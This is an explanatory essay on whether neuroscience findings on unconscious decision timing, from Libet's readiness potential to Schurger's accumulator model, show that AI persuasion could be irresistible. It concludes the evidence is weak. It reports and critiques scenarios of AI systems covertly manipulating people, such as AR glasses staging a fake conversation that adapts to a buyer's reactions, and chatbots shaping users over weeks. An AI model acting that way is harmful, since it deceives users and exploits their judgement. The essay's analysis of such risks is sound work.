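# Does the Timing of Unconscious Decisions Show That AI Persuasion Could Be Irresistible?

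## The argument that AI could persuade people before they can think

AI persuasion is the use of an artificial intelligence system, such as a chatbot or a recommendation feed, to change what people believe, want or do. Most concern about it is over familiar methods, such as well-chosen arguments, false claims, flattery and messages tailored to one reader. A more radical concern is based on the fact that the brain begins to respond to the world, and to prepare movements, before the person is aware of it. Some writers infer that an AI could influence this early stage and determine what someone will do before that person has had a chance to think.

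Part of the argument goes back to the 1980s, when the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet recorded brain activity that began hundreds of milliseconds before participants reported an intention to move. His experiments set off a long dispute about free will. The narrower question about AI is whether a warning, a pause or second thoughts can still make a difference when a machine tries to persuade someone. Addressing that question doesn't require settling the dispute about free will.

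### Who makes the claim, and on what grounds

*Can AI push the boundaries of privacy and reach the subconscious mind?* (Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, 2023) reports on the work of Ignasi Beltran de Heredia, a Spanish law professor who describes two ways AI could influence people below awareness. AI could collect data about people's lives and arrange their options so that they make a particular choice. It could also work through applications or devices to "directly create impulses that are irresistible for our subconscious mind". He calls the second method "currently less developed" but expects it to spread as machines improve. He compares the result to the Pied Piper of Hamelin, saying that people will dance without knowing why.

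Beltran de Heredia Ruiz (2023) gives his grounds in *Algoritmos y condicionamiento por debajo del nivel consciente*, a law-journal article that calls for an absolute legal ban on such techniques. He cites an estimate that 95% of brain activity is unconscious, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that we witness a decision's arrival but not its formation. He also argues that algorithms given enormous records of people's behaviour can detect patterns that those people could not put into words. He does not cite Libet or any measured delay between brain activity and awareness. Dennett's remark at least describes an order of events, but the 95% figure does not, because the brain keeps a person breathing and upright without awareness and would do so whether or not conscious thought determined that person's choice of job.

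Gesnot (2025), an independent researcher, reports in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* that "some researchers" foresee a "persuasive singularity", a point at which AI influences human psychology so well that resistance becomes "nearly impossible for the average person". Gesnot bases this on psychological profiling and the exploitation of known biases, and points to three trends that could bring it closer: interfaces that read brain activity, computing built into homes and clothing, and fake media made in real time. Gesnot also discusses timing, but of messages rather than of decisions in the brain. A system could learn to deliver its message late at night or under stress, when people think less critically. Gesnot says that this future is not inevitable, and the safeguards listed include a deliberate delay before someone shares a doubtful story or completes an impulse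 purchase, which can help only if people's second thoughts can still change what they do.

The best-known slogan comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who told the World Economic Forum that "we are now hackable animals" (Harari, 2020, *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*). In his formula, biological knowledge times computing power times data equals the ability to hack humans. He says the Gestapo and the KGB could not do this because nobody then understood enough biology or had enough data and computing power. In *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, an interview with Nautilus, Harari adds that free will is a myth, since science knows only deterministic processes, random ones and mixtures of the two, and that people who believe in it are the easiest to manipulate. The hacking he describes is quite ordinary. A manipulator finds a fear or hatred that someone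 already has and feeds it, for instance by showing a false crime story to a person with a bias against immigrants. This doesn't depend on the timing of unconscious decisions, because somebody who knew your fears could exploit them even if every decision you made were conscious from the start.

Louis Rosenberg, of the company Unanimous AI, describes a more specific mechanism in *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026). The system tries to influence a user, detects the user's reaction, adjusts its tactics, and repeats. Rosenberg compares this loop to a thermostat, which switches a heater on and off until the house reaches the temperature someone has set. In Rosenberg's example, a man who wants a new car sits in a coffeehouse wearing AI glasses. The glasses add a lifelike couple to the next table, and the couple chat about how happy they are with a certain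 model. When sensors show that his attention rises at the mention of the engine, the couple talk more about the engine. The danger here comes from the system adapting to his reactions. Rosenberg also worries that an agent could present facts faster than anyone can check them, but checking facts takes minutes or hours, so that concern doesn't depend on whether the brain makes decisions before the person is aware of them.

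The claim about timing itself appears in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, an essay by Cavalli in the magazine Noema. Cavalli describes Libet's experiments and also holds that some persuasive systems shape behaviour "before deliberate awareness has a chance to intervene". That is nearly the whole argument, but Cavalli does not derive the claim about persuasion from the experiments. The passage about AI draws instead on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, effortful thinking. Cavalli writes that the experiments "only matter so far", and mentions Dennett's view that findings like these probably reveal no more than a lag.

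Cultural theory had a version of this idea before it was applied to AI. An essay published by Open! describes the theorist Brian Massumi's "missing half second", the interval when the body has responded to an event but the mind has not yet registered it. Digidata's newsletter piece *The Machine That Predicts Your Next Thought* applies a similar idea to data from the nervous system and warns of systems that "act on mental processes before conscious awareness".

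When the European Union first drafted a ban on subliminal AI techniques, Grady (2022), in *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, called the fear of "technology-enabled mind control" unfounded. Even if Grady is right about that, much of what Harari and Rosenberg argue is unaffected, because a persuader who knows a person's weaknesses and adapts to each reply does not need subliminal messages.

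### The argument in five premises

Put together at full strength, these warnings yield the following chain.

1. Unconscious processes fix a choice before the person is aware of choosing.
2. This holds for choices that matter to the person, and not only for trivial ones.
3. A message from outside can steer those processes without the person noticing.
4. Reflection then comes too late to stop or reverse the result.
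5. An AI can do this reliably, across people.

If all five are true, AI persuasion could be irresistible. This argument is a reconstruction: most of the writers above assert only parts of it, and none defends the whole. Beltran de Heredia comes nearest to saying that choices form before awareness and that a machine could reach the place where they form. The claim that deliberation arrives late comes from Cavalli. James and colleagues (2026) make a weaker claim in *Algorithmic Seduction*, an opinion article on AI in marketing. They write that algorithmic nudging "often skips this thinking process", which doesn't imply that it does so for everyone. The claim that AI could reach whole populations comes from Harari, who speaks of hacking "everyone", and from the prediction that Gesnot reports. Hardly anybody argues for the step from trivial choices to important ones. Harari discusses whom to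 marry and what to study, but he bases those cases on data and growing trust in algorithms, not on the timing of brain activity.

Suppose the brain fixes the moment at which someone lifts a finger before that person knows it. We can't conclude anything from this about how people choose a pension or a president until somebody shows that such choices form in the same way. Even if they do, outsiders might be unable to influence the process, or it might respond to years of experience but hardly at all to a sentence on a screen. A message that did influence it could set off a reaction that the person drops ten seconds later. And a technique that defeats the second thoughts of one person in fifty would not be irresistible for people in general, though it would be a serious matter for that person and for anyone who can send it to millions.

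Someone can reject the claim that choices are made before awareness begins and still think that AI will become a very strong persuader.

### The terms, in one coffeehouse

When the couple at the next table praise the engine, Rosenberg's car buyer feels a slight liking for the car. This is an affective response, a quick feeling of liking, disliking, fear or attraction towards something. A person is aware of something if they are conscious of it and could report it. The buyer is aware of the conversation but not that a sponsor paid for it, and he may not be aware that it has made him like the car more. A person can therefore be aware of a message without being aware of its purpose or its effect.

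By the time he finishes his coffee, he may have an intention, which is an aim to do something, such as visit the dealer on Saturday. Deliberation is weighing the reasons for and against buying, such as the price, the running costs and whether the old car would last another year. A decision is the commitment that settles what he will do unless something changes it. A leaning towards the car, an urge to buy it and the first activity in the muscles that will move his pen are not yet decisions.

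Reflective control is the ability to notice, weigh, stop or revise a response in light of one's reasons. James and colleagues describe autonomy similarly, as the ability to notice influence, pause, resist a momentary impulse and revise a decision over time. Revision is important here because it can happen after a decision has been made. A buyer who signs in a rush of enthusiasm, learns that evening that the couple were an advertisement and cancels the order has made a poor decision quickly, but he has kept reflective control over the outcome.

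Persuasion is any attempt to change what people believe, want or do by communicating with them, and it can consist of good reasons. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in their judgment, rather than by offering reasons they can assess. The staged couple manipulate the buyer, whereas a sales agent that identified itself and gave accurate fuel figures would persuade him without manipulating him.

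The line between persuasion and manipulation is disputed. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds that notions of manipulation differ in how they treat incentives, intent, covertness and harm. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) discusses the proposal that manipulation bypasses a person's capacity for rational deliberation, and the objection that it is unclear what counts as bypassing. Defining manipulation as trickery leaves out charm, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. The objection to "bypassing" matters here because AI would bypass deliberation if the argument were sound. The five premises give the word a testable meaning: the message steers the choice without the person noticing, and the person has no chance to correct it by reflecting.

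### What "irresistible" has to mean

An influence is irresistible if no warning, delay or reflection realistically open to the person would have changed the outcome. For example, a person's pupil narrows when a torch shines into their eye, even if they were warned and are determined to stop it. People often mistake three weaker properties for irresistibility.

An influence can be effective on average without changing what most people do. A supermarket that moves chocolate to the checkout may sell more of it, even if most customers still don't buy any.

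Influence can go unnoticed. A diner may order the second wine on the list because the restaurant put it there, without realizing that its position mattered. Once told, the diner can choose again. AI has many opportunities for this kind of influence because users often mistake manipulative dialogue for ordinary helpfulness, as *AI Watchdog* (2026) observes. Hiding influence is not enough to make it irresistible, though, and influence can also work in the open. Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (2026) gives the example of buyers who know that a company is selling them coolness and pay extra anyway. Even people who learn that an AI is influencing them may not know how to respond, as *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) points out.

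An influence can take effect before a person thinks and still be reversed by thinking. A gardener who mistakes a coiled hose for a snake jumps back before thinking, then realizes within a second or two that it's a hose and picks it up.

The difference between strong and irresistible influence affects what counts as evidence. Suppose 30 in 100 people choose a certain product when they see no message, and 45 in 100 people in a similar group choose it after talking to an AI. The average effect is large, at 15 percentage points, but it doesn't show whether people could resist the influence. Testing that requires further groups who have the same conversation and then get a warning, or a night to sleep on it. If the figure drops from 45 to 33, most of the influence was resistible. If it stays at 45 whatever realistic protection people receive, the claim that the influence is irresistible begins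 to look plausible, though one would still have to explain why 55 people didn't choose the product.

Beltran de Heredia Ruiz fairly points out that nobody can observe what a particular person would have done without the hidden influence, so nobody can prove it in court. Researchers can use random assignment to measure the effect on a group, by comparing people who differ only in what they were exposed to, but they cannot tell which of the 45 would have chosen otherwise.

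His phrase should also be read carefully, because it applies "irresistible" to impulses. A person may be unable to prevent an impulse to eat a slice of cake, yet still not eat it.

### From milliseconds to weeks

The durations in this debate differ by a factor of millions, but they are easy to confuse. The shortest come from the laboratory. University of Notre Dame's *Am I free?* reports that in Libet's experiment the brain appeared ready to flex the hand about 350 milliseconds before participants experienced a decision to do so. Closer to Truth's *Libet's Mind Time* recounts that Libet also proposed that neural activity must build for up to about half a second before a sensation becomes conscious. The table compares these durations with the time persuasion takes.

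| Duration | What fits into it |
|---|---|
| About 70 milliseconds | A delay between sight, sound and touch that can already stop a virtual object from seeming real, on Rosenberg's account |
| About 350 milliseconds | The gap between brain activity and the reported intention to move in Libet's experiment |
| Up to about 500 milliseconds | The build-up that Libet proposed for a conscious sensation |
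| A few seconds | Reading a short message, or pressing a button to buy |
| Minutes | A conversation in which an AI adjusts to each reply |
| Hours or days | Sleeping on a purchase, or asking a friend about it |
| Weeks or longer | A relationship with a chatbot, built up over many visits |

Some of the more troubling possibilities are at the bottom of the table. An article in To Vima warns that AI systems could slowly shift how people interpret the world by controlling what they see. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) considers how a chatbot might learn from a user's requests, corrections and return visits and use this to shape the next encounter, though it presents this tighter loop as a hypothesis, not a measured effect. A half-second delay in awareness is not evidence for such slow influence, whether or not it occurs. Three weeks contain about 3.6 million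 half-seconds, and the person spends many of them awake and away from the chatbot. If influence over that length of time does defeat reflection, it probably does so by changing the beliefs and attachments that people reflect with, and it would have plenty of time to do that through material they are aware of seeing.

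## What Libet and the brain-prediction studies measured

The first premise is that unconscious processes fix a choice before the person is aware of choosing. Libet's experiment is the usual evidence for this, and later studies using brain scanners and electrodes inside the brain seem to strengthen it. All of these studies compare brain activity recorded by an instrument with the moment of awareness reported by the participant.

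### Recording the readiness potential

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records small voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of a great many brain cells, and most of that activity is unrelated to the movement a researcher wants to study. In 1964 Hans Helmut Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke found a way around this problem for self-initiated movements, which people make at a moment they choose, without an outside signal. Armstrong, Sale and Cunnington (2018) describe the method in *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*. Participants flexed a finger repeatedly, at irregular intervals of 15 to 25 seconds, while other electrodes detected when the finger muscles became active. Kornhuber and Deecke then aligned the brain recordings to the start of each movement and averaged them.

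Averaging works because unrelated activity is as likely to push the voltage up as down, so it tends to cancel out, while anything that regularly precedes the movement remains. If the signal is 5 microvolts and the unrelated activity typically varies by 20, nobody could see the signal in a single recording. Averaging over 40 movements divides the unrelated variation by the square root of 40, or about 6.3, leaving roughly 3 microvolts, and the signal begins to stand out.

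A slow negative drift in voltage began about 1.5 seconds before the movement. Kornhuber and Deecke called it the *Bereitschaftspotential*, or readiness potential. Its early part comes from regions that include the supplementary motor area, which lies near the top of the brain along the midline and helps prepare movements. About 400 milliseconds before the movement, the drift steepens and becomes strongest on the side of the brain opposite the hand about to move.

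The method has two drawbacks. A gradual rise in the average need not occur before any single movement, because abrupt jumps in brain activity that come at a different moment before each movement also average out to a gentle slope. And because the recordings are aligned to the movement, the average includes only activity that was followed by a movement.

### Libet's experiment, step by step

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, tried to find out when people become aware of intending to move, which Kornhuber and Deecke had not asked. They recruited six college students, but one student's recordings were too poor for much use, so the results come from the other five, who each attended at least six sessions.

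The student reclined in a lounge chair and looked at a small round screen about two metres away. A spot of light travelled around the edge like the second hand of a clock, but completed a circle every 2.56 seconds, so each "second" on the dial lasted about 43 milliseconds. The student waited for one full turn and then, at any time, flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand. In most sessions the researchers also told students to let the urge "appear on its own", without planning when to act. Electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active. A few seconds later, the student reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Researchers call this reported intention time W. Each series of forty movements gave one averaged readiness potential and one average W.

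The researchers also tested how accurately people could use this clock. In some series, the student kept still, received a faint electrical pulse on the hand at an unpredictable moment, and reported when they felt it. In others, the student moved as before but reported when they actually moved.

In the series in which all 40 movements felt spontaneous, the main part of the readiness potential began on average 535 milliseconds before the muscle became active, a figure usually rounded to 550. W averaged 204 milliseconds before muscle activity across all series. For the typical spontaneous series, this leaves the gap of about 350 milliseconds that popular accounts quote. When students recalled some planning ahead, the potential began about a second before the movement, but W was still 233 milliseconds before it. Students placed the skin pulse about 50 milliseconds too early on average. If they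 made the same error about their intentions, the true time was nearer 150 milliseconds before the movement, and the gap was wider.

Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain "evidently 'decides'" to start the movement, or at least begins preparing for it, before the person can report any such decision. Deciding is different from preparing, because a brain can prepare for a movement that never happens. The experiment measured when the activity began, not whether it was a decision or preparation. Later researchers have proposed that much of the slow rise in activity is random fluctuation that eventually reaches a threshold. Libet and colleagues considered an early version of that idea and replied that something would still have had to start the process.

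Libet and his colleagues described the movement they studied as "one very limited form" of voluntary act and extended their conclusion only to other spontaneous acts performed without deliberation. They wrote that the evidence did not exclude conscious initiation and control when a person deliberates first, and that a person might consciously veto even a spontaneous act.

Sixteen years later, Libet's *Do We Have Free Will?* suggested that the same sequence may apply to all voluntary acts, because W had stayed at about 200 milliseconds even when students had roughly planned when to move. But Libet separated deliberation about what to do from the final intention "to act now", and observed that someone can deliberate all day and never act. His broader claim is about that final intention. If it is right, the car buyer's brain starts to move the pen before he is aware of starting to sign, but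 that doesn't explain how he came to want the car.

### Predicting which button a person will press

Libet's students had only one movement to make, so the readiness potential could at most indicate that a movement was coming. To claim that the brain has already chosen between options, a researcher has to give people options. Soon, Brass and colleagues did this in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity.

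Participants lay in the scanner and watched a stream of letters that changed every half second. Whenever they felt the urge, they pressed a button with either the left or the right index finger, then picked out the letter that was on the screen when they decided. The choice was arbitrary, meaning they had no reason to prefer either option. The presses came on average 21.6 seconds into each trial, which left a long period of earlier brain activity to examine. Participants placed almost 89% of their decisions in the last second before the press.

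The researchers then trained a pattern-recognition program on scans labelled "left" or "right" according to the press that followed, and tested it on new scans. They repeated this for small patches across the brain and for successive moments before the decision. Activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, carried information about the choice seven seconds before the time at which participants reported making it. Blood oxygen lags behind the activity of brain cells by a few seconds, so the brain activity may have come up to ten seconds before the reported decision. A second region, towards the back of the brain near the midline, also predicted the choice. The accuracy was modest, at around 60% compared with 50% by chance.

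Soon and colleagues could also predict when people would press the button, up to five seconds ahead, but mainly from the supplementary and pre-supplementary motor areas. Different regions therefore seemed to be involved in what people did and when they did it. The seven-second lead in predicting what people would do is also too long to be explained by misreading a clock, an old objection to Libet's method.

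The same group repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner, imaging only the front of the brain. In *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, Bode, He and colleagues (2011) analysed eleven people and found predictive activity from about 7.5 seconds before the reported decision. Accuracy peaked at 57%, just before the decision. In questionnaires afterwards, no participant reported having thought about the decisions in advance.

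Electrodes inside the brain gave much higher accuracy. Surgeons had implanted them in twelve people with drug-resistant epilepsy to find where their seizures began. In *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex* (2011), Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman gave these patients a version of Libet's task on a laptop and recorded from 1,019 neurons, or small clusters of neurons, while the patients pressed a key. Of the 760 in the medial frontal lobe, the region around the supplementary motor area, 17% changed their firing rate in the last 400 milliseconds before W. Only 8% did so in the temporal lobe, about what chance would produce there. Some neurons fired faster as W approached and others nearly stopped firing, and the number of neurons changing their rate grew over roughly a second and a half.

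A program could predict the decision to move with over 80% accuracy 700 milliseconds before W, using the activity of 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area. *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) puts the lead at 500 milliseconds, after allowing for the 400-millisecond stretch of activity used for each prediction. The patients had already agreed to press a key at some point, so the program was predicting when they would do it. Nine of the twelve patients had no choice of which finger to use, so the 80% is not directly comparable with the 60% accuracy from brain scans.

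Electrical stimulation shows what happens when a researcher changes brain activity, which recordings alone cannot show. Triggiani and colleagues describe operations in which surgeons passed a current into the supplementary motor area and patients reported an urge to move. When surgeons stimulated part of the parietal lobe, patients felt a strong intention to move a limb. With a stronger current there, patients believed they had moved, although no muscle had become active.

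A defender of the first premise can therefore cite three recording methods that found brain activity before the reported intention. Some of that activity carries information about which option the person will choose, and electrical current applied to related regions can produce the feeling of intending. This evidence makes it hard to maintain that the brain begins to respond only after a conscious intention to press a button. But the premise is stronger than that, because it holds that the choice is already fixed by the time the person becomes aware of the intention.

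### What 60% accuracy amounts to

The difference between a choice that is fixed and one that merely leans to one side can be put in numbers. A bit is the amount of information that settles a question with two equally likely answers. If a person is equally likely to press left or right, an observer who learns which it will be gains one bit. An observer who can only predict the press with accuracy *p*, and is wrong equally often in both directions, gains

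1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits.

At 60% accuracy, the information per press is 1 − 0.442 − 0.529, or about 0.03 bits. Over 100 presses, the observer would get 60 right, compared with 50 by tossing a coin. The 57% accuracy in the second scanner study gives about 0.014 bits. Allefeld, Soon and colleagues (2013) point out in *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks* that the program classified patterns averaged over a whole run of presses, so both figures are probably too high for any single press.

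The calculation measures how much information the program extracted from the scans, which give a blurred view of the brain, so it doesn't show that the brain was 97% undecided. The same program did better on the motor cortex a few seconds after the decision, but its accuracy reached only about 75%, which is worth 0.19 bits. By then the participant had already pressed the button and the choice was fixed. So 60% accuracy seven seconds ahead might reflect poor detection of a choice the brain had already settled, or equally, fairly good detection of a slight leaning that could still have changed. The argument for irresistible persuasion depends on the first interpretation, but the scans are no stronger evidence for it than for the second.

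Predictions can also reach 60% accuracy without a brain scan, because people who try to behave randomly switch between options too often. Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, repeated the button task with 20 students and no scanner. For the 12 students who met the original study's criterion of roughly balanced left and right presses, they predicted each press from the one before it with 61.6% accuracy, slightly better than the brain scans had managed. When they included 19 of the 20 students, accuracy fell to 55.4%, which they could not distinguish from chance. If traces of the last press lingered in the brain, a program might pick them up and appear to be reading the next choice. Lages and Jaworska said that this was not enough to dismiss the original finding, partly because a lingering trace should fade with time, whereas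 the scan-based predictions improved as the next decision approached.

The original group tested this objection. Allefeld and colleagues reanalyzed the presses from the 2008 experiment and found that the previous press predicted the next one with 64% accuracy. Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, then tested whether the scans contained leftovers from the last press. If they did, a program should be able to identify that press from the scans more accurately than it predicted the next one. They found no usable information about the last press. This is a good answer to the simplest version of the objection, and the predictive activity does seem to concern the coming choice, though nobody can say how strongly it constrains that choice.

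### How accurately people can time an intention

No instrument can check when someone became aware of an intention. The premise about what happens before a person is aware therefore depends on people's own reports, which the discussion so far has mostly taken at face value. The skin pulses in Libet's experiment tested whether students could time a sensation, but they could not show that students were equally good at timing a wish.

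Some of Libet's results were odd. On average, students reported moving 86 milliseconds before the muscle became active. Libet and colleagues suggested that students were noticing the brain's outgoing command rather than the movement. Three of the five students also said that movements occasionally surprised them, with no urge beforehand, yet the average W for those series came before the movement.

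One explanation is that people partly work out the time of their intention afterwards, by noticing that they moved and inferring that they must have intended it shortly before. Triggiani and colleagues review two experiments that tested this by interfering after the movement had begun. In the first, by Banks and Isham, participants pressed a button that gave no click or other feedback to the finger. A beep seemed to mark the press but came 5 to 60 milliseconds after it. The later the beep, the later participants said they had formed the intention. In a further test, participants watched their own hand on a video delayed by 120 milliseconds, and their reported intention moved 44 milliseconds later. Because the beep came after the press, it could not have changed when the intention occurred, so it must have changed the report.

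Lau and colleagues applied a magnetic pulse over the pre-supplementary motor area, either as the participant moved or 200 milliseconds afterwards, and compared the reported times of intention with those from trials in which the coil pointed away from the head. The real pulse shifted the reported intention 9 milliseconds earlier when applied during the movement and 16 milliseconds earlier when applied afterwards. A pulse half a second or more after the movement had no such effect, and neither did one over the primary motor cortex. The shifts are tiny, but they suggest that 200 milliseconds after the movement, the brain is still estimating when the intention occurred.

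The reported time of an intention also varies with the procedure and the participant. Libet and colleagues found that students who had just completed a series reporting when they moved placed their intentions about 50 milliseconds earlier than students who reported intentions first, although with so few sessions the difference was of borderline significance. Two later studies in the review by Triggiani and colleagues also found that the order made a difference. The speed of the clock and the number of marks on its face affected the reports too. In studies whose instructions said "urge" rather than "intention", the gap between intention and movement was 28 milliseconds longer. Highly hypnotisable people placed their intention about 20 milliseconds *after* the movement on average, which can hardly be right if the intention produced the movement.

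None of these shifts comes close to 350 milliseconds, so a defender of Libet can reasonably say that the readiness potential would still come first. The more serious difficulty is that "the moment of awareness" may not be a single moment. Matsuhashi and Hallett, who did not use a clock, asked participants to move as soon as they thought of moving, but to cancel the movement if they heard a tone after having the thought. Because the tones came at unpredictable times, the researchers could work out from the cancelled movements that the thought became available 1.42 seconds before the movement, over a second earlier than Libet's W. They interpreted this as a stage at which people can detect an intention if prompted to check, but would not yet report it unprompted.

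Brain activity still came first in that experiment, with a readiness potential that began 2.17 seconds before the movement. But during much of the period that would count as unconscious by Libet's clock, participants could notice their intention and act on what they noticed. That kind of access to an intention matters to whether a person could respond to a warning, and a clock reading given from memory misses it.

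### Which findings have held up

The order of events has been the most robust finding. A 2021 meta-analysis by Braun and colleagues, which Triggiani and colleagues summarise, pooled almost four decades of Libet-style experiments and found that brain activity began an average of 479 milliseconds before the reported intention. That average comes from only six published studies, because most researchers who used the clock did not report when the readiness potential began. Across 33 studies, the reported intention came an average of 122 milliseconds before the movement, considerably later than Libet's 204. Results varied widely between studies. Among experiments with healthy volunteers, one found an average of 58 milliseconds, and another found 408 when participants were free to cancel the key press at the last moment.

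Dominik and colleagues tried to repeat Libet's whole experiment, including the skin pulses, which few others have done. The times their participants gave were later than those of Libet's students, by about 105 milliseconds for intentions and 193 milliseconds for pulses. Dominik and colleagues suspected that practice explained the difference. Libet's students had begun their early sessions by timing 25 pulses, and the researchers told them the correct answers after every five. Libet's figure of 200 milliseconds may therefore partly reflect how he trained five people.

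Researchers have also found activity that builds up before self-initiated movements in studies that don't depend on a clock. Sakata, Itoh and colleagues (2017), in *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation*, scanned people who squeezed a hand whenever they chose, and found that the supplementary motor area became active several seconds beforehand. Researchers have recorded similar build-ups from single neurons in monkeys. The human single-neuron results are harder to generalise because they come from a dozen patients whose doctors had placed the electrodes for medical reasons.

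There is less evidence that brain activity can predict *which* option a person will choose. The 2008 study, its 2011 repetition and a 2013 experiment in which 17 people chose between adding and subtracting numbers all come from one research group, and all found accuracies not far above chance. According to Lages and Jaworska, the 2008 study excluded 24 of its 36 candidates, who pressed one button much more often than the other. The exclusions were technically sound, because a program can beat chance by always guessing a person's favourite button. But they mean that the best-known evidence that the brain chooses ahead of awareness comes from twelve people selected for showing no marked preference between the options.

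## Whether the readiness potential marks a decision at all

For decades most researchers, like Libet, saw the slow rise of the readiness potential as a sign of planning and preparation. In *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) proposed instead that activity in the brain's movement areas fluctuates all the time, and that in Libet's task a movement begins when a fluctuation happens to carry the activity over a threshold. In their model, the slow rise appears because researchers line up their recordings by the moment of movement and average them. If this is right, the commitment to move comes only about 150 milliseconds before the button press, and the earlier part of the readiness potential precedes any decision.

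### Noise, a leak and a threshold

Accumulator models began as explanations of judgements about the outside world. A driver who sees a dark shape in fog takes in a little uncertain evidence at a time, and brakes once the running total reaches a threshold. Libet's task offers no evidence about when to move, but Schurger and colleagues suggested that the brain uses the same mechanism there. In their model, the total rises partly because of random activity in the nervous system and partly because of a weak, steady push towards pressing the button at some point, since participants know that each trial requires one press. The total also leaks, and it leaks faster the higher it gets.

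In a computer simulation, the total *x* changes at each small step of time by

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*) Δ*t* + *cξ* √Δ*t*

and the simulated movement begins when *x* first reaches the threshold *β*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the 2012 model |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | Accumulated activity | Starts at 0 |
| *I* | Constant input: the pressure to move at some point | 0.11 |
| *k* | Leak: how fast *x* drains away | 0.5 |
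| *c* | Size of the random fluctuations | 0.1 |
| *ξ* | A new random number at each step, from a bell curve centred on 0 | Standard deviation 1 |
| Δ*t* | Length of a step | 0.001 seconds |
| *β* | Threshold | 0.298 |

Without noise, the level *x* would never reach the threshold of 0.298. The constant input adds 0.11 per second and the leak removes 0.5*x* per second, so the two balance at *x* = 0.11/0.5 = 0.22, and the level never rises above that. After *t* seconds it is 0.22 × (1 − e^(−0.5*t*)), which gives 0.14 after two seconds and 0.20 after five.

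Random fluctuations carry *x* the rest of the way to the threshold. Once *x* has settled around 0.22, it varies with a standard deviation of *c*/√(2*k*), which is 0.1. The threshold is only 0.078 higher, so an upward fluctuation of less than one standard deviation is enough to reach it, and one usually occurs within seconds. Doubling the threshold would widen the gap to 3.8 standard deviations, and the simulated participant would hardly ever move. With the published values, the constant input makes a movement likely fairly soon, and the noise determines exactly when it happens.

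Schurger and colleagues argue that only the crossing of the threshold should be called a "decision". They compare it to tipping the first in a row of dominoes, where someone quick enough could still stop the fall by removing one further along. In their own experiment, participants reported an urge to move 152 milliseconds before the press on average, close to the estimated time of the crossing. They argue that people feel no urge before then because the brain has not yet decided. This agreement is only suggestive, because a late beep or a change of procedure can easily shift the time at which people report an intention.

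Their everyday example is someone reading a newspaper with a cup of coffee within reach. The reader put the cup there to drink from it and will take another sip sooner or later, but there may be no reason to reach for it now rather than half a second later.

### How averaging turns fluctuations into a ramp

Suppose a gauge in a harbour records the water level, which wanders up and down over several seconds, and a bell rings whenever the level reaches a red mark. Someone averages the readings from the five seconds before each ring. Every recording ends at the mark, and a tenth of a second earlier the water was probably just below it, because the level changes gradually. Four or five seconds earlier the water could have been almost anywhere, so the average for that time is close to the usual level. The average curve therefore starts nearly flat and then climbs to the mark, even though nothing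 in the harbour was preparing to ring the bell.

The climb is gradual because the level at one moment resembles the level just before it, a property called autocorrelation. If each reading were independent of the last, the average would stay flat until the final reading and then jump. In the model, the leak determines how long a fluctuation lasts. Left alone, a deviation from the resting level shrinks by about 40% in one second and 63% in two, which is slow enough to produce a ramp as long as the readiness potential. Crayfish show a similar build-up in the second or two before they start walking, and Schurger and colleagues suggest that this is because human and crayfish nervous systems share this kind of slow fluctuation.

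Averaging backwards from movements also leaves out every fluctuation that did not lead to a movement. Suppose activity climbs steeply 100 times in an hour and reaches the threshold for movement 20 times. A laboratory that keeps only the seconds before each movement will find a climb before all 20, and may conclude that the climb is how the brain produces a movement. The full hour of data would show that the other 80 climbs led to no movement. To claim that the build-up fixes the choice, a researcher needs to know how often a build-up leads to a movement, and recordings that contain only movements cannot provide that number. Schurger and colleagues raise the same difficulty about the single-neuron recordings from epilepsy patients, because each stretch of data in that study also ended in a key press.

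Schurger and colleagues expect near misses to be common, but their experiment did not count them. Attempts to detect an intention to move from a continuous EEG, so that a person could control a device by thought, offer some indirect support. A detector has to deal with all the fluctuations that are not followed by movement, and Schurger and colleagues think this may be why the readiness potential has been of little use for this purpose. *Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025) cites one attempt that reached 78% accuracy but recognised an upcoming movement only about 0.62 seconds ahead on average, whereas the averaged potential begins more than 1.5 seconds ahead.

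A few people show no standard readiness potential before voluntary actions, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Differences in Intersubject Early Readiness Potentials Between Voluntary and Instructed Actions*. Schurger and colleagues found no readiness potential in two of their 16 participants. This is weak evidence that people can move without one, because differences in anatomy or electrode position could hide the signal.

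### Waiting times, clicks and realistic noise

Schurger and colleagues tested their model on a version of Libet's task in which participants pressed a button. They chose the input, leak and threshold so that the simulated waiting times had the same distribution as the real ones. With those values fixed, they averaged the simulated activity leading up to each threshold crossing and compared the curve with the EEG of the 14 people who showed a readiness potential. From three seconds before the press until 150 milliseconds before it, the simulation accounted for 96% of the variation in the real curve. This match wasn't guaranteed, because the researchers had chosen the values from behaviour alone, and nearby values fitted the curve less well. But other models can also produce a smooth ramp, which isn't a very distinctive shape.

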